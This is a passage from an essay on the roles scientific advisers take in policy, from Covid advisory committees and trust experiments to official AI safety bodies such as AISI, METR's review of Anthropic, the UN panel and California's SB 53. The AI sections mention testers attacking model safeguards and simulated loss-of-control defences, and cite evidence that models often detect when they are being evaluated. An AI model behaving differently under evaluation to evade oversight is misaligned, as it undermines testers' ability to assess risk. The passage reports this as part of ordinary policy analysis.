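| Moderate mainstreamers | 45% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Issue advisors | 29% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Issue advocates | 14% | 5.9 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
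| Honest brokers | 12% | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

The moderate mainstreamers avoided strong answers about politics and neutrality. They may move between roles, as Pannell found he had done, or they may never have thought much about the question.

Issue advisors and honest brokers both keep out of politics, and differ only in how far they think their expertise should settle policy. The name "honest brokers" is generous, because none of the nine statements was about whether the scientists set out several options. Pure scientists, who just want to publish papers and leave policy alone, would have given much the same answers, so the honest-broker group may include many of them.

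The issue advisors, nearly a third of the sample, are more worrying from Pielke's point of view because they described themselves as neutral but also wanted to use their expertise to bring about "scientifically appropriate measures". The Leopoldina did something close to this when it called a lockdown essential from a scientific perspective. If so many scientists see no conflict between being neutral and promoting particular measures, many who look like stealth advocates may sincerely believe they are neutral.

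Most respondents also wanted science to have a strong say in policy. On a separate seven-point scale, the Americans averaged 5.4 and the Germans 4.9, and only about one in ten in each country scored below the midpoint. They differed most over whether science should be able to intervene in policy "in case of doubt", which the Americans mostly supported (5.3) and the Germans on average did not (3.7). Among the Americans, each extra point on the overall scale doubled the odds of being an issue advocate instead of a moderate mainstreamer, but there was no such link among the Germans. In both countries, scientists with more progressive politics were more likely to be issue advocates.

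The survey also included an experiment on whether scientists publicise only the findings that suit them. Each scientist read one of three versions of a description of a research project on the virus. In one, the results suggested that Covid had become endemic, which would weaken the case for restrictions. In another, they suggested that it had not, and the third gave no results. The scientists then rated how important it was to tell the public what the study meant for policy, for example by warning society against wrong decisions. If they were selective, opponents of restrictions would have been keener to publicise the endemic result, and supporters would have been keener to publicise the opposite result.

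Bienzeisler found no such pattern. The average rating was between 4.9 and 5.3 out of 7 for every version in both countries. Issue advocates were keener than the others to communicate, but they were equally keen whatever the study had found.

This is mildly reassuring, though Bienzeisler goes too far in concluding that the scientists "show no interest in distorting policy disputes". Only 6% of the invited Americans and 9% of the invited Germans took part, and people seldom describe themselves as selective. Participants were asked what a colleague should do in a hypothetical case. Only 58 of the Germans thought further restrictions acceptable, so about 20 of them read each version, too few to reveal a modest bias. Participants were also asked whether to publicise a finding, not how to word it. Fauci was willing to discuss herd immunity but adjusted the number he gave. Bienzeisler also left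 out authors who worked for government health departments, so officials like Fauci weren't in the sample.

### The honest broker and the "epistocrat"

Pielke expects people to stop trusting scientists who present their politics as science. The closest test of this idea is Post and Bienzeisler's *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (2024). They use "epistocrat" to mean a scientist who claims that research proves a policy right.

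Researchers ran the same experiment on three German disputes: whether to close schools during the third wave of Covid in spring 2021, whether to ban domestic flights because of climate change, and whether to shoot wolves in residential areas. Nearly 2,000 adults took part in each experiment. Participants first gave their views on the issue, then read a short news item about a fictitious professor, Justus Schmidt, and rated how far they trusted him and his evidence.

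Each person read one of four versions. In the dispute over schools, Schmidt was either an epidemiologist who favoured closing them or a child psychiatrist who favoured keeping them open. As an epistocrat, the epidemiologist said that politicians "must now listen to the science and close schools". As a broker, he said that schools clearly contributed to infections but that closing them had harmful side effects, and that society should openly discuss how to weigh these effects. The paragraph about his research was identical in both versions.

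The table shows how much more people trusted Schmidt as a broker than as an epistocrat, in points on a seven-point scale. The right-hand column, calculated by combining the published regression coefficients, shows this difference among people who disagreed with him, meaning those whose views were about 1.5 points further from his than the average person's.

| What Schmidt favoured | Average gain in trust | Gain among people who disagreed |
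|---|---|---|
| Keeping schools open | None (0.03) | 0.3 |
| Closing schools | 0.15, borderline | No clear gain |
| Continuing domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Banning domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Shooting wolves | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Protecting wolves | 0.37 | 0.6 |

The gains came mainly from people who disagreed with Schmidt. Post and Bienzeisler class the effects on this group as medium-sized on the topics of flights and wolves. People who already agreed with him mostly trusted him equally in either style. The exception was the psychiatrist, who lost about 0.2 points of trust among opponents of Covid restrictions when he stopped insisting that schools stay open. Trust in the evidence followed a similar pattern, and even the epidemiologist's findings gained some credibility among people who disliked restrictions.

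Trust depended more on agreement with the expert than on the expert's style. Each extra point of support for Covid restrictions was associated with half a point more trust in the epidemiologist, so someone at 6 on that scale would trust him about two points more than someone at 2. The broker's style narrowed such gaps only slightly. It had the least effect in the dispute over schools, perhaps because people had been hearing about Covid for a year and had already made up their minds about the experts. The Leopoldina might therefore have gained only a little trust by wording its statement more carefully, though there were other good reasons to do so.

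Schmidt gives reasons for one policy and admits that his research covers only part of the problem. This makes him closer to a mild, open issue advocate than to Pielke's honest broker, who would lay out several policies and their consequences. The epistocrat is closer to a stealth advocate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for being candid about value judgements, but it provides little evidence on whether people would trust a committee more for giving ministers a list of options.

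There was also no version in which Schmidt only reported his findings, so nobody can tell whether the broker gained trust or the epistocrat lost it. Post and Bienzeisler acknowledge that the epistocrat may simply have seemed ruder. They partly checked this in the study on wolves, where the broker's advantage came almost entirely from readers' impression that the article left room for public debate. Rudeness is therefore a less likely explanation, although they didn't measure it directly.

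### When advocacy costs trust

Other researchers have found that advocates lose no credibility. In a Dutch study, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) used Pielke's terms to compare a science arbiter with an issue advocate. They gave 996 people an article by a fictitious professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The arbiter's version explained that greener gardens would make large cities about half a degree cooler. The advocate's version added that the professor had removed his own tiles, that everyone should "get rid of those garden tiles", and that the government should help pay for it.

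Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, at 5.3 out of 7 against 5.1 for the arbiter. They thought him no more competent or expert, but more sensitive and more concerned about society. His advantage was smaller among readers who worried less about climate change, and the least concerned rated him below the arbiter.

*Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024), a ten-country experiment, also found no general penalty for speaking out. Its 8,441 participants saw short reports of invented discoveries, and some reports mentioned that the scientist had been outspoken about the issue in public and on social media. Participants rated these scientists as more honest by about 0.03 points on a four-point scale, a tiny difference even if it isn't due to chance.

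Two American experiments did find that people viewed activist scientists less favourably. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed people profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first experiment, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought this scientist slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures and interviews, but no less persuasive. In the second, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for helping to block trains. Participants again viewed the activist less favourably, and they also trusted other scientists in the same field less.

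Partisanship seems to damage credibility even more. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) used real tweets to write profiles of imaginary academics, which they showed to 1,700 Americans. On average, people found strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. For moderate Republicans the penalty was 9%, and for moderate Democrats 7%. Results were similar in a second sample of 2,000 people.

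Within these averages, responses differed by party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally but trusted Republican academics less, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republican academics to all others. The 135 journalists in the study were similarly partisan. Because many of them were liberal, as a group they rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones but did not rate Democratic academics clearly lower.

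The experiments disagree partly because researchers defined advocacy differently. The outspoken scientists in the ten-country study supported no particular policy. The Dutch professor recommended one, but he said "As a scientist, I believe" and admitted that the effects were hard to calculate. Post and Bienzeisler's epistocrat claimed that his policy followed from the science, and the American activists had joined a movement or a party. Scientists seem to lose trust when they go beyond openly recommending a policy, either by claiming that it follows from the science or by taking a side in a wider political fight. But this pattern comes from comparing separate studies, and nobody has yet tested all these forms of advocacy in one experiment.

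The comparison scientist also matters. In the first experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, the non-activist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist saw no strong divide between research and activism. Each participant read both profiles, so the contrast was hard to miss. Each Dutch reader saw only one article, and fewer than 40% of those who read the advocate's version thought personal views had shaped it, which suggests that many may not have noticed any advocacy. The advocate also told a story about his own garden, and people may have liked him for that more than for his recommendation.

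The topic probably explains a good deal of the Dutch result too, since few people feel strongly about garden tiles. In an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), cited by Alabrese and colleagues, advocacy barely affected climate scientists' credibility except when they supported nuclear power. In another experiment, described by Thürmer and colleagues, climate scientists became more credible when they suggested education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation. A lockdown is more like regulation than like an education campaign, so the Dutch result is a poor guide to what Independent SAGE could expect.

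In a ten-country study, Younger-Khan and colleagues found that people in Poland trusted the research of outspoken scientists a little less, while people in Singapore trusted the scientists more and people in Turkey trusted their research more. They found no significant effect in the United States, where activists and partisans lost credibility in the other experiments. Americans evidently don't object to every scientist who speaks up, so country alone doesn't explain that loss. The discoveries in the study were about subjects such as heat storage and genetics, and the researchers deliberately avoided polarised topics like vaccines and climate change.

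Even an arbiter may lose trust on a polarised topic. Alabrese and colleagues also tested profiles of economists who shared politically charged research. Republicans trusted these economists less when the research conflicted with Republican views, even if the economists had given no sign of supporting a party. This result supports Pielke's argument that intent doesn't matter once a dispute is political enough.

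*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries trust scientists and think they should engage more in policymaking. But "engage" could mean answering a minister's questions, listing options or campaigning, so an arbiter and an advocate could both claim to be doing what the public wants. In an American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

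Scientists may worry too much about the penalty for political posts. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict its size, the scientists expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found.

### Advisers who stand close to politicians

SAGE's members had a different problem, since they appeared beside ministers who said they were following the science. *'Follow the science'* (Seyd, Hamm and colleagues, 2024) tested what people in Britain and the United States wanted from Covid advisers. In February 2022, about 750 people in each country saw four pairs of imaginary scientists advising their government, with eight features of the scientists varied at random. For each pair, they chose which scientist they would trust more for information about Covid.

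Competence had the largest effect. People chose scientists with high-quality work 62% of the time and those with low-quality work 34% of the time. Independence had the second-largest effect. People chose scientists who relied on the evidence alone 61% of the time and those who adjusted their decisions to suit politicians 40% of the time. Openness about data and willingness to admit mistakes also helped, by 10 to 12 percentage points.

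It made no difference whether the scientists also considered the needs of business. This result gives no reason to think that adding economics to SAGE's remit would have reduced public trust in the committee.

The result about independence is harder to apply. An adviser who changes a decision to please a minister has both lost their independence and done the job badly, and people may have been reacting to either. Nobody outside the committee could have known at the time that the SAGE modellers were guessing what ministers would accept, so the guess could hardly have affected public trust.

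Some people distrust scientists simply for associating with politicians. In *They never appear on TV*, a survey in South Africa and Germany, one respondent said that well-known scientists "usually push government agendas", and another trusted only those who were never associated with politicians. These individual comments don't show how common the view is, but they suggest that an official arbiter can look like a government advocate to some people, regardless of the committee's terms of reference.

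Outside groups such as Independent SAGE avoid that suspicion but may raise others. Pielke warned that shadow advisory bodies could damage trust in experts generally, but none of these experiments tests this directly. They all involved individual scientists, whereas the British public heard from two rival committees for more than a year. The closest evidence is the loss of trust in a whole field after a scientist's arrest, but Independent SAGE held weekly briefings and did not use civil disobedience such as blocking trains.

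### Whether trust is deserved

All these experiments measure whether people trust an adviser. Those that use fictional scientists can't show much about whether an adviser deserves that trust, because a fictional scientist has no record of being right or wrong.

In Post and Bienzeisler's experiment, Schmidt's findings were the same in both versions, so the evidence was equally good, but people trusted it more when he spoke as a broker than as an epistocrat. Either the epistocrat made them too suspicious of sound evidence or the broker made them too confident in it, and the experiment cannot show which. Their lower trust in the epistocrat himself is easier to defend, because he claimed that his data could settle a question about values.

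Advisers can also win more trust than they deserve through the role they adopt. Suppose an adviser's forecasts come true six times in ten, but a pleasant, modest manner persuades people that nine in ten will. People are then more likely to rely on a bad forecast. Fauci probably lost some trust when he admitted adjusting his herd immunity figure, and he deserved to lose it on that subject.

Hyde argues in *Science Shouldn't Be Political* that politicised science can still be objective, but that scientific institutions lose substantial trust when they take part in politics. One of Hyde's examples is the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In an experiment that Post and Bienzeisler describe, Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated the journal as less well informed about science than did those who read about its new design. The endorsement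 gave them a reason to doubt the journal's political neutrality but little reason to think its papers were worse.

Other scientists can often judge better than the public whether an adviser deserves trust. *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, points out that only a scientist's peers can properly assess whether the research is objective. An advocate might therefore keep the public's trust but lose that of colleagues, or the reverse, and a survey of the public would not show whether colleagues trust the advocate.

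### Whether the advice leads to better decisions

None of these studies tests whether one role leads to better decisions. The Dutch researchers came closest when they asked people with gardens whether they felt they should make them greener. Overall, people who read the advocate's advice felt no more called to act than those who read the arbiter's. Even a large effect would have shown only that advocacy persuades people, which improves decisions only if the advice is good.

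Post and Bienzeisler didn't ask whether readers changed their minds about the policy. They suspect that the epistocrat may be more persuasive than the broker. If so, a government might have to choose between more trust and more compliance. They cite a study by Petersen and colleagues (2021) in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in the authorities but made people less willing to take the vaccine.

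The participants in these experiments were also the wrong audience for this purpose, because they were members of the public and arbiters and brokers mainly advise ministers. A minister can question an adviser at length, ask for another option and see the advice before the media report it.

A better test would give experienced officials the same evidence about an invented epidemic as answers to their questions, one recommendation, or a list of options. The officials would first write down what they wanted to achieve and which harms they most wanted to avoid. Researchers could then check how often each kind of advice led officials to a policy that met their aims, how long they took, and whether they noticed when the advice left out a good option. This experiment could show whether Pielke's honest broker is worth the extra time, which surveys of public trust cannot do.

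## Official advice on AI safety: government testers, expert panels and California's working group

Governments began setting up official advisory bodies on AI safety before anyone had tested which kind of advice leads to better decisions. Britain has an institute that tests AI models, the United Nations has a scientific panel, and California's governor asked a group of academics for a report. None of them publicly tells politicians which law to pass, but an arbiter, an honest broker or even an advocate could do the same.

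### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test the most capable AI models, sometimes before release, to see whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also study whether people could lose control of them. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

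Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before he left AISI, he explains that its testing depends on how far a risk has developed. Companies broadly agree on how people might misuse models to make biological weapons and have built safeguards against it, so AISI's researchers try to break those safeguards. Experts agree much less about loss of control. No company had defences against it when AISI began studying them, so one team simulated defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring.

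SAGE mostly answered questions the government sent it. Ministers also set AISI's broad remit, and when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute, the government said it would concentrate on serious security risks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. But within that remit, AISI's researchers have considerable freedom to choose their subjects, and Irving found that good results tended to bring them more. AISI can therefore investigate a danger before any minister asks about it.

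This freedom gives more influence to the researchers' own views about which dangers matter. Irving praises AISI for being "uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". That is a good reason to work there, but people who share a worry may look harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. Pielke's advice to mix people with different political views on a committee would apply here too.

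AISI publishes research and many of its test results. Irving mentions its results on Mythos, an Anthropic model, which attracted wide attention in the UK and other governments. But much of its work happens "behind the scenes". In his first few days, officials asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, safety promises AI companies made at a summit in 2024, so that the technical details would be right. He also joined meetings of machine learning experts, lawyers, civil servants and policy specialists about how the government should engage with AI.

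Checking technical wording is a job for an arbiter. The meetings are harder to classify, because advisers discussing how a government should act might describe several options or press for one. Irving doesn't say which he did, and the public has no minutes to consult, as was the case with SAGE until the end of May 2020. AISI's published tests fit the arbiter's role well, but outsiders can't tell whether its private advice does.

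### What a test can settle

Suppose AISI gives two groups of 100 untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon (the figures here are invented). Ten people succeed in the group with only a search engine, and 30 succeed in the group that also has an AI model. The testers can report that the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, give or take about 11.

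A minister wants to know how much danger this adds. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts to make such a weapon each year, *s*₀ the chance that one succeeds without the model, and *s*₁ the chance with it. The number of extra successes a year is

*n* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

If the laboratory task is the only obstacle and someone makes a serious attempt every two years, the model adds one successful attack a decade. If someone tries only once in 20 years, it adds one a century. The test measures only the part in brackets. Intelligence agencies have to estimate *n*, and somebody still has to judge whether the model's contribution to medicine or the economy justifies one more attack a century, which is a question of values that better testing cannot settle.

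Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If testers find one way round a safeguard, they have proved that it can fail. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, because that rate would produce 100 straight failures about one time in 20. At that rate, 30,000 of a million attempts by real users would succeed. Models may also behave differently under test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's working group, cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

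A company might nevertheless present a clean result as official approval. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American counterpart, from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalls that its staff always took care to say "we are not a safety certification agency", because they ran only a narrow range of tests. He thought companies had joined the voluntary scheme partly out of self-interest, since they could say that outsiders had tested their models, and the tests might help to limit their liability after a disaster. Ministers used SAGE's authority in much the same way when they said they were following the science.

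### METR at Anthropic

An arbiter that tests products needs access to them, and the companies usually decide how much it gets. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with several leading developers and is also a partner of AISI. METR acknowledges on its website that these companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for the work.

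METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR answered a factual question as an arbiter should, with a central estimate and a range.

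However, the public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

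Private access was useful even with these limits. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed it was so close to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

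METR also checked Anthropic's conclusions about danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR left the threshold to others, as Betz recommends, but it was set by the company under review rather than by an elected government.

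Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a proper check on the company. He objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people.

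Anthropic accepts part of the principle behind this criticism. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The announcement also said that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

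METR published conclusions that made the August report look too reassuring, which counts against the harshest version of Gyges's argument. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose its words carefully, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it has done so.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The science of how people might lose control of AI is still too young to offer settled methods that an auditor could apply. METR's assessment illustrates her concern, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and only people who have seen it can argue about which is right.

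In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means AI that repeatedly improves itself), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, because he wants Congress to see the whole assessment. Such a legal power would make an official tester less dependent on goodwill. Elected politicians could see the evidence, though the public might not.

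### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give all governments the same evidence. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, written by 40 experts from 37 countries in their personal capacity. The panel's forerunner was the International AI Safety Report, for which 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

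One of the panel's main findings is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, but its report makes no policy recommendations. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, this was meant to keep the panel strictly evidence-based and prevent its work from becoming politicised. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. They acknowledged that the evidence on AI's macroeconomic and environmental effects was too uneven for firm conclusions.

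This puts the panel closest to the science arbiter. But a panel can avoid recommendations and still describe options, as an honest broker does. It could compare what would probably happen if governments required independent tests before release, required companies to publish their own tests, or did neither. A factual baseline is a good start for governments that want such a comparison, but they would still have to do most of the work themselves.

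The panel also differs from an ordinary arbiter because governments don't set its questions. Governments do help define the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and they approve its summaries for policymakers. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how countries argued over whether to copy this. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

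The richer countries largely got what they wanted. Ministers therefore can't restrict the panel to a narrow question, as the British government could with SAGE, but the panel may also fail to study what ministers most need to know. It reports every year, while the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. The panel can also publish briefs between reports, though these receive less scientific scrutiny.

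Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke found that four of its 40 experts worked mainly for big American technology firms, some of which faced accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. An employee who serves in a personal capacity still has a conflict of interest, because they may worry about annoying their employer.

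The panel has reason to include industry scientists. METR's work at Anthropic shows that much of the relevant evidence exists only inside companies, and a panel without industry scientists might misunderstand it. The four industry members also can't outvote the other 36. The greater danger is that the others will defer to them on subjects where the companies know the most. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing members' interests and asking members not to draft findings about their own employers' products.

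### Bengio as chair and campaigner

Bengio has also signed open letters about the risks of AI, and in 2024 he publicly supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. A reader might therefore wonder whether the panel's evidence supports the policies he favors because it is strong or because he helped choose it.

Pielke's scheme does not forbid campaigning and advising at the same time, and Pielke has done so himself. But the UN panel's chairs have unusual power. The General Assembly left the rules on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports vague, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. In the IPCC, governments settle these rules.

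The earlier International AI Safety Report provides some evidence in Bengio's favour. Bommasani and colleagues note that it recorded where experts disagreed. Some expected AI to advance slowly, others rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the report found partial evidence for all three views. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. This is the argument from inductive risk again, with both sides stated. An advocate using the report to press for early action would probably have left out the possibility that such action might prove unnecessary.

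This does not prove that every choice of evidence was balanced. People who oppose regulation may also distrust the panel because of its co-chair, however careful the report is. None of the experiments on trust tested a committee led by a campaigner.

When Bengio argues for a law, he could say that he is not speaking for the panel. The panel could also ask someone else to lead its discussion of any evidence that bears directly on a law he has supported. He could keep campaigning, and readers would have better reason to trust the parts of the report that support his positions.

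### California after the veto

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He then asked three academics to lead a working group on AI policy: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so she and Bengio were both official advisers with known positions on it. Bengio was one of the outside experts who reviewed the group's draft.

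The group published the draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) welcomed the report as a step forward. The group wrote that its report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation", and offered eight principles instead. Among other things, it said policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks, companies should disclose more about their models, the law should protect whistleblowers, and a reporting system should collect information about harm after a model's release.

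The group wrote that the principles "form a package", meaning that a legislator was supposed to use all of them together rather than choose among them. An honest broker might have compared four options: leaving existing law alone, making companies publish their safety plans, requiring independent audits, and requiring a licence before release. Each would cost developers a different amount and give the public different protection. No chapter of the report compares such options, and the main chapters explain how to make disclosure and incident reporting work.

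California's working group came closest to acting as an honest broker when it discussed which companies a law should cover. It described four kinds of threshold and compared them by when regulators would know whether a company was covered, how easy each threshold was to measure, and whether outsiders could verify the measurement.

| What the threshold measures | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
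| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, since small companies can build risky models |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
| The model's abilities | Results of tests for finding software flaws | Promising, but experts must agree which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not have the information |

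The group ranked the thresholds but gave legislators who disagree with the last column enough information to rank them differently. It said the choice of threshold should depend on the law's purpose. For example, a legislator who wanted to protect start-ups might exempt small businesses, while one who wanted to prevent cyberattacks might use test results.

On the larger question, the group was an issue advocate, though a mild and mostly open one. It took no position on any bill but argued for more transparency, which favoured some bills over others. Newsom had already asked for "suitable guardrails", so the group could reasonably assume that he wanted some, but his request left open whether they should consist mainly of disclosure.

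The group also played down the drawbacks of its approach, arguing that AI companies were so far from best practice that they could become more transparent with little or no loss of privacy, security or innovation. This factual claim may well be right for modest disclosures. But legislators who accept it have less reason to compare transparency with other policies, just as the elimination chapter in Australia's roadmap left ministers few trade-offs to consider.

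In its favour, the group summarised objections from more than 60 submissions on the draft, including many it did not accept. Some respondents thought it was unfair to compare AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies had been more cooperative. Others disagreed about whether thresholds based on computing power were necessary or nearly useless. Readers of the California report learned more about what critics thought than readers of Independent SAGE's report on masks, because Independent SAGE had refused to print Pollock's note.

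### What SB 53 took from the report

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, before the group published its draft report. At first, the bill would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025, a few weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements for transparency and incident reporting and said he had based them on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September.

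| Subject | What the working group favoured | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Companies disclose their practices and tests before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incidents | Developers must report harm, and users may | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public may |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger |
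| Outside testing | More independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Who is covered | Don't rely on computing power alone, and update thresholds | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year, and requires annual reviews |

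The report probably influenced the bill's provisions on disclosure and incident reporting, given the timing and Wiener's acknowledgement. But those ideas could also have come from elsewhere. The group itself noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills that would make companies publish safety protocols, and that many AI companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks. The report deserves less credit for the whistleblower protections, which were in the bill before the report came out, and hardly any for the CalCompute computing cluster. SB 1047 had already included the cluster, and the group treated public funding for computing power as outside its scope.

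Wiener and his colleagues followed only part of the advice on thresholds. They used computing power as a first filter, as the group had suggested, but added the developer's revenue, although the group had warned against general measures of company size. They could reasonably argue that a large company can handle more paperwork than a start-up. But a small company with a dangerous model would have fewer duties, and legislators had to decide whether to accept that risk.

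Their largest departure from the report concerned outside testing. The group had called third-party assessment "essential", because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build. It also wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose. METR published most of these details about its work at Anthropic, but SB 53 gave it no right to enter the company or to publish what it found there.

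## AI safety researchers as advocates, and the arguments over which role they should take

Campaign groups also co-sponsored SB 53 and negotiated over it with the governor's office and the AI industry, according to *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours thinks these groups were crucial to the law's passage, though it also hopes to recruit more advocates. Advocates meet lawmakers, build coalitions, and organise protests and calls to politicians. Some researchers who study the risks of AI do this work too, including some employed by the companies they want governments to regulate.

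### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

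They reasoned that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so each might slow down only if it could check that the others were doing the same. Nobody has yet built a reliable way to check. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI backed the signatories' idea as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

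The signatories were issue advocates because they asked for one policy and described no alternatives. But issue advocates, as Pielke defines them, narrow the choices, and this policy would give governments a choice they don't yet have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) similarly describes Anthropic's earlier campaigns as attempts to "preserve optionality" until the effects of AI became clearer.

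However, creating an option isn't neutral. Once governments have paid for tools to slow AI down, a slowdown becomes easier, so people who oppose a slowdown have a reason to oppose the tools. The signatories also held a wider range of views than their careful joint text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath it of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. Seventy-six people added comments, which let readers see some of their differences, whereas Independent SAGE had kept such differences out of its report on masks.

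### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

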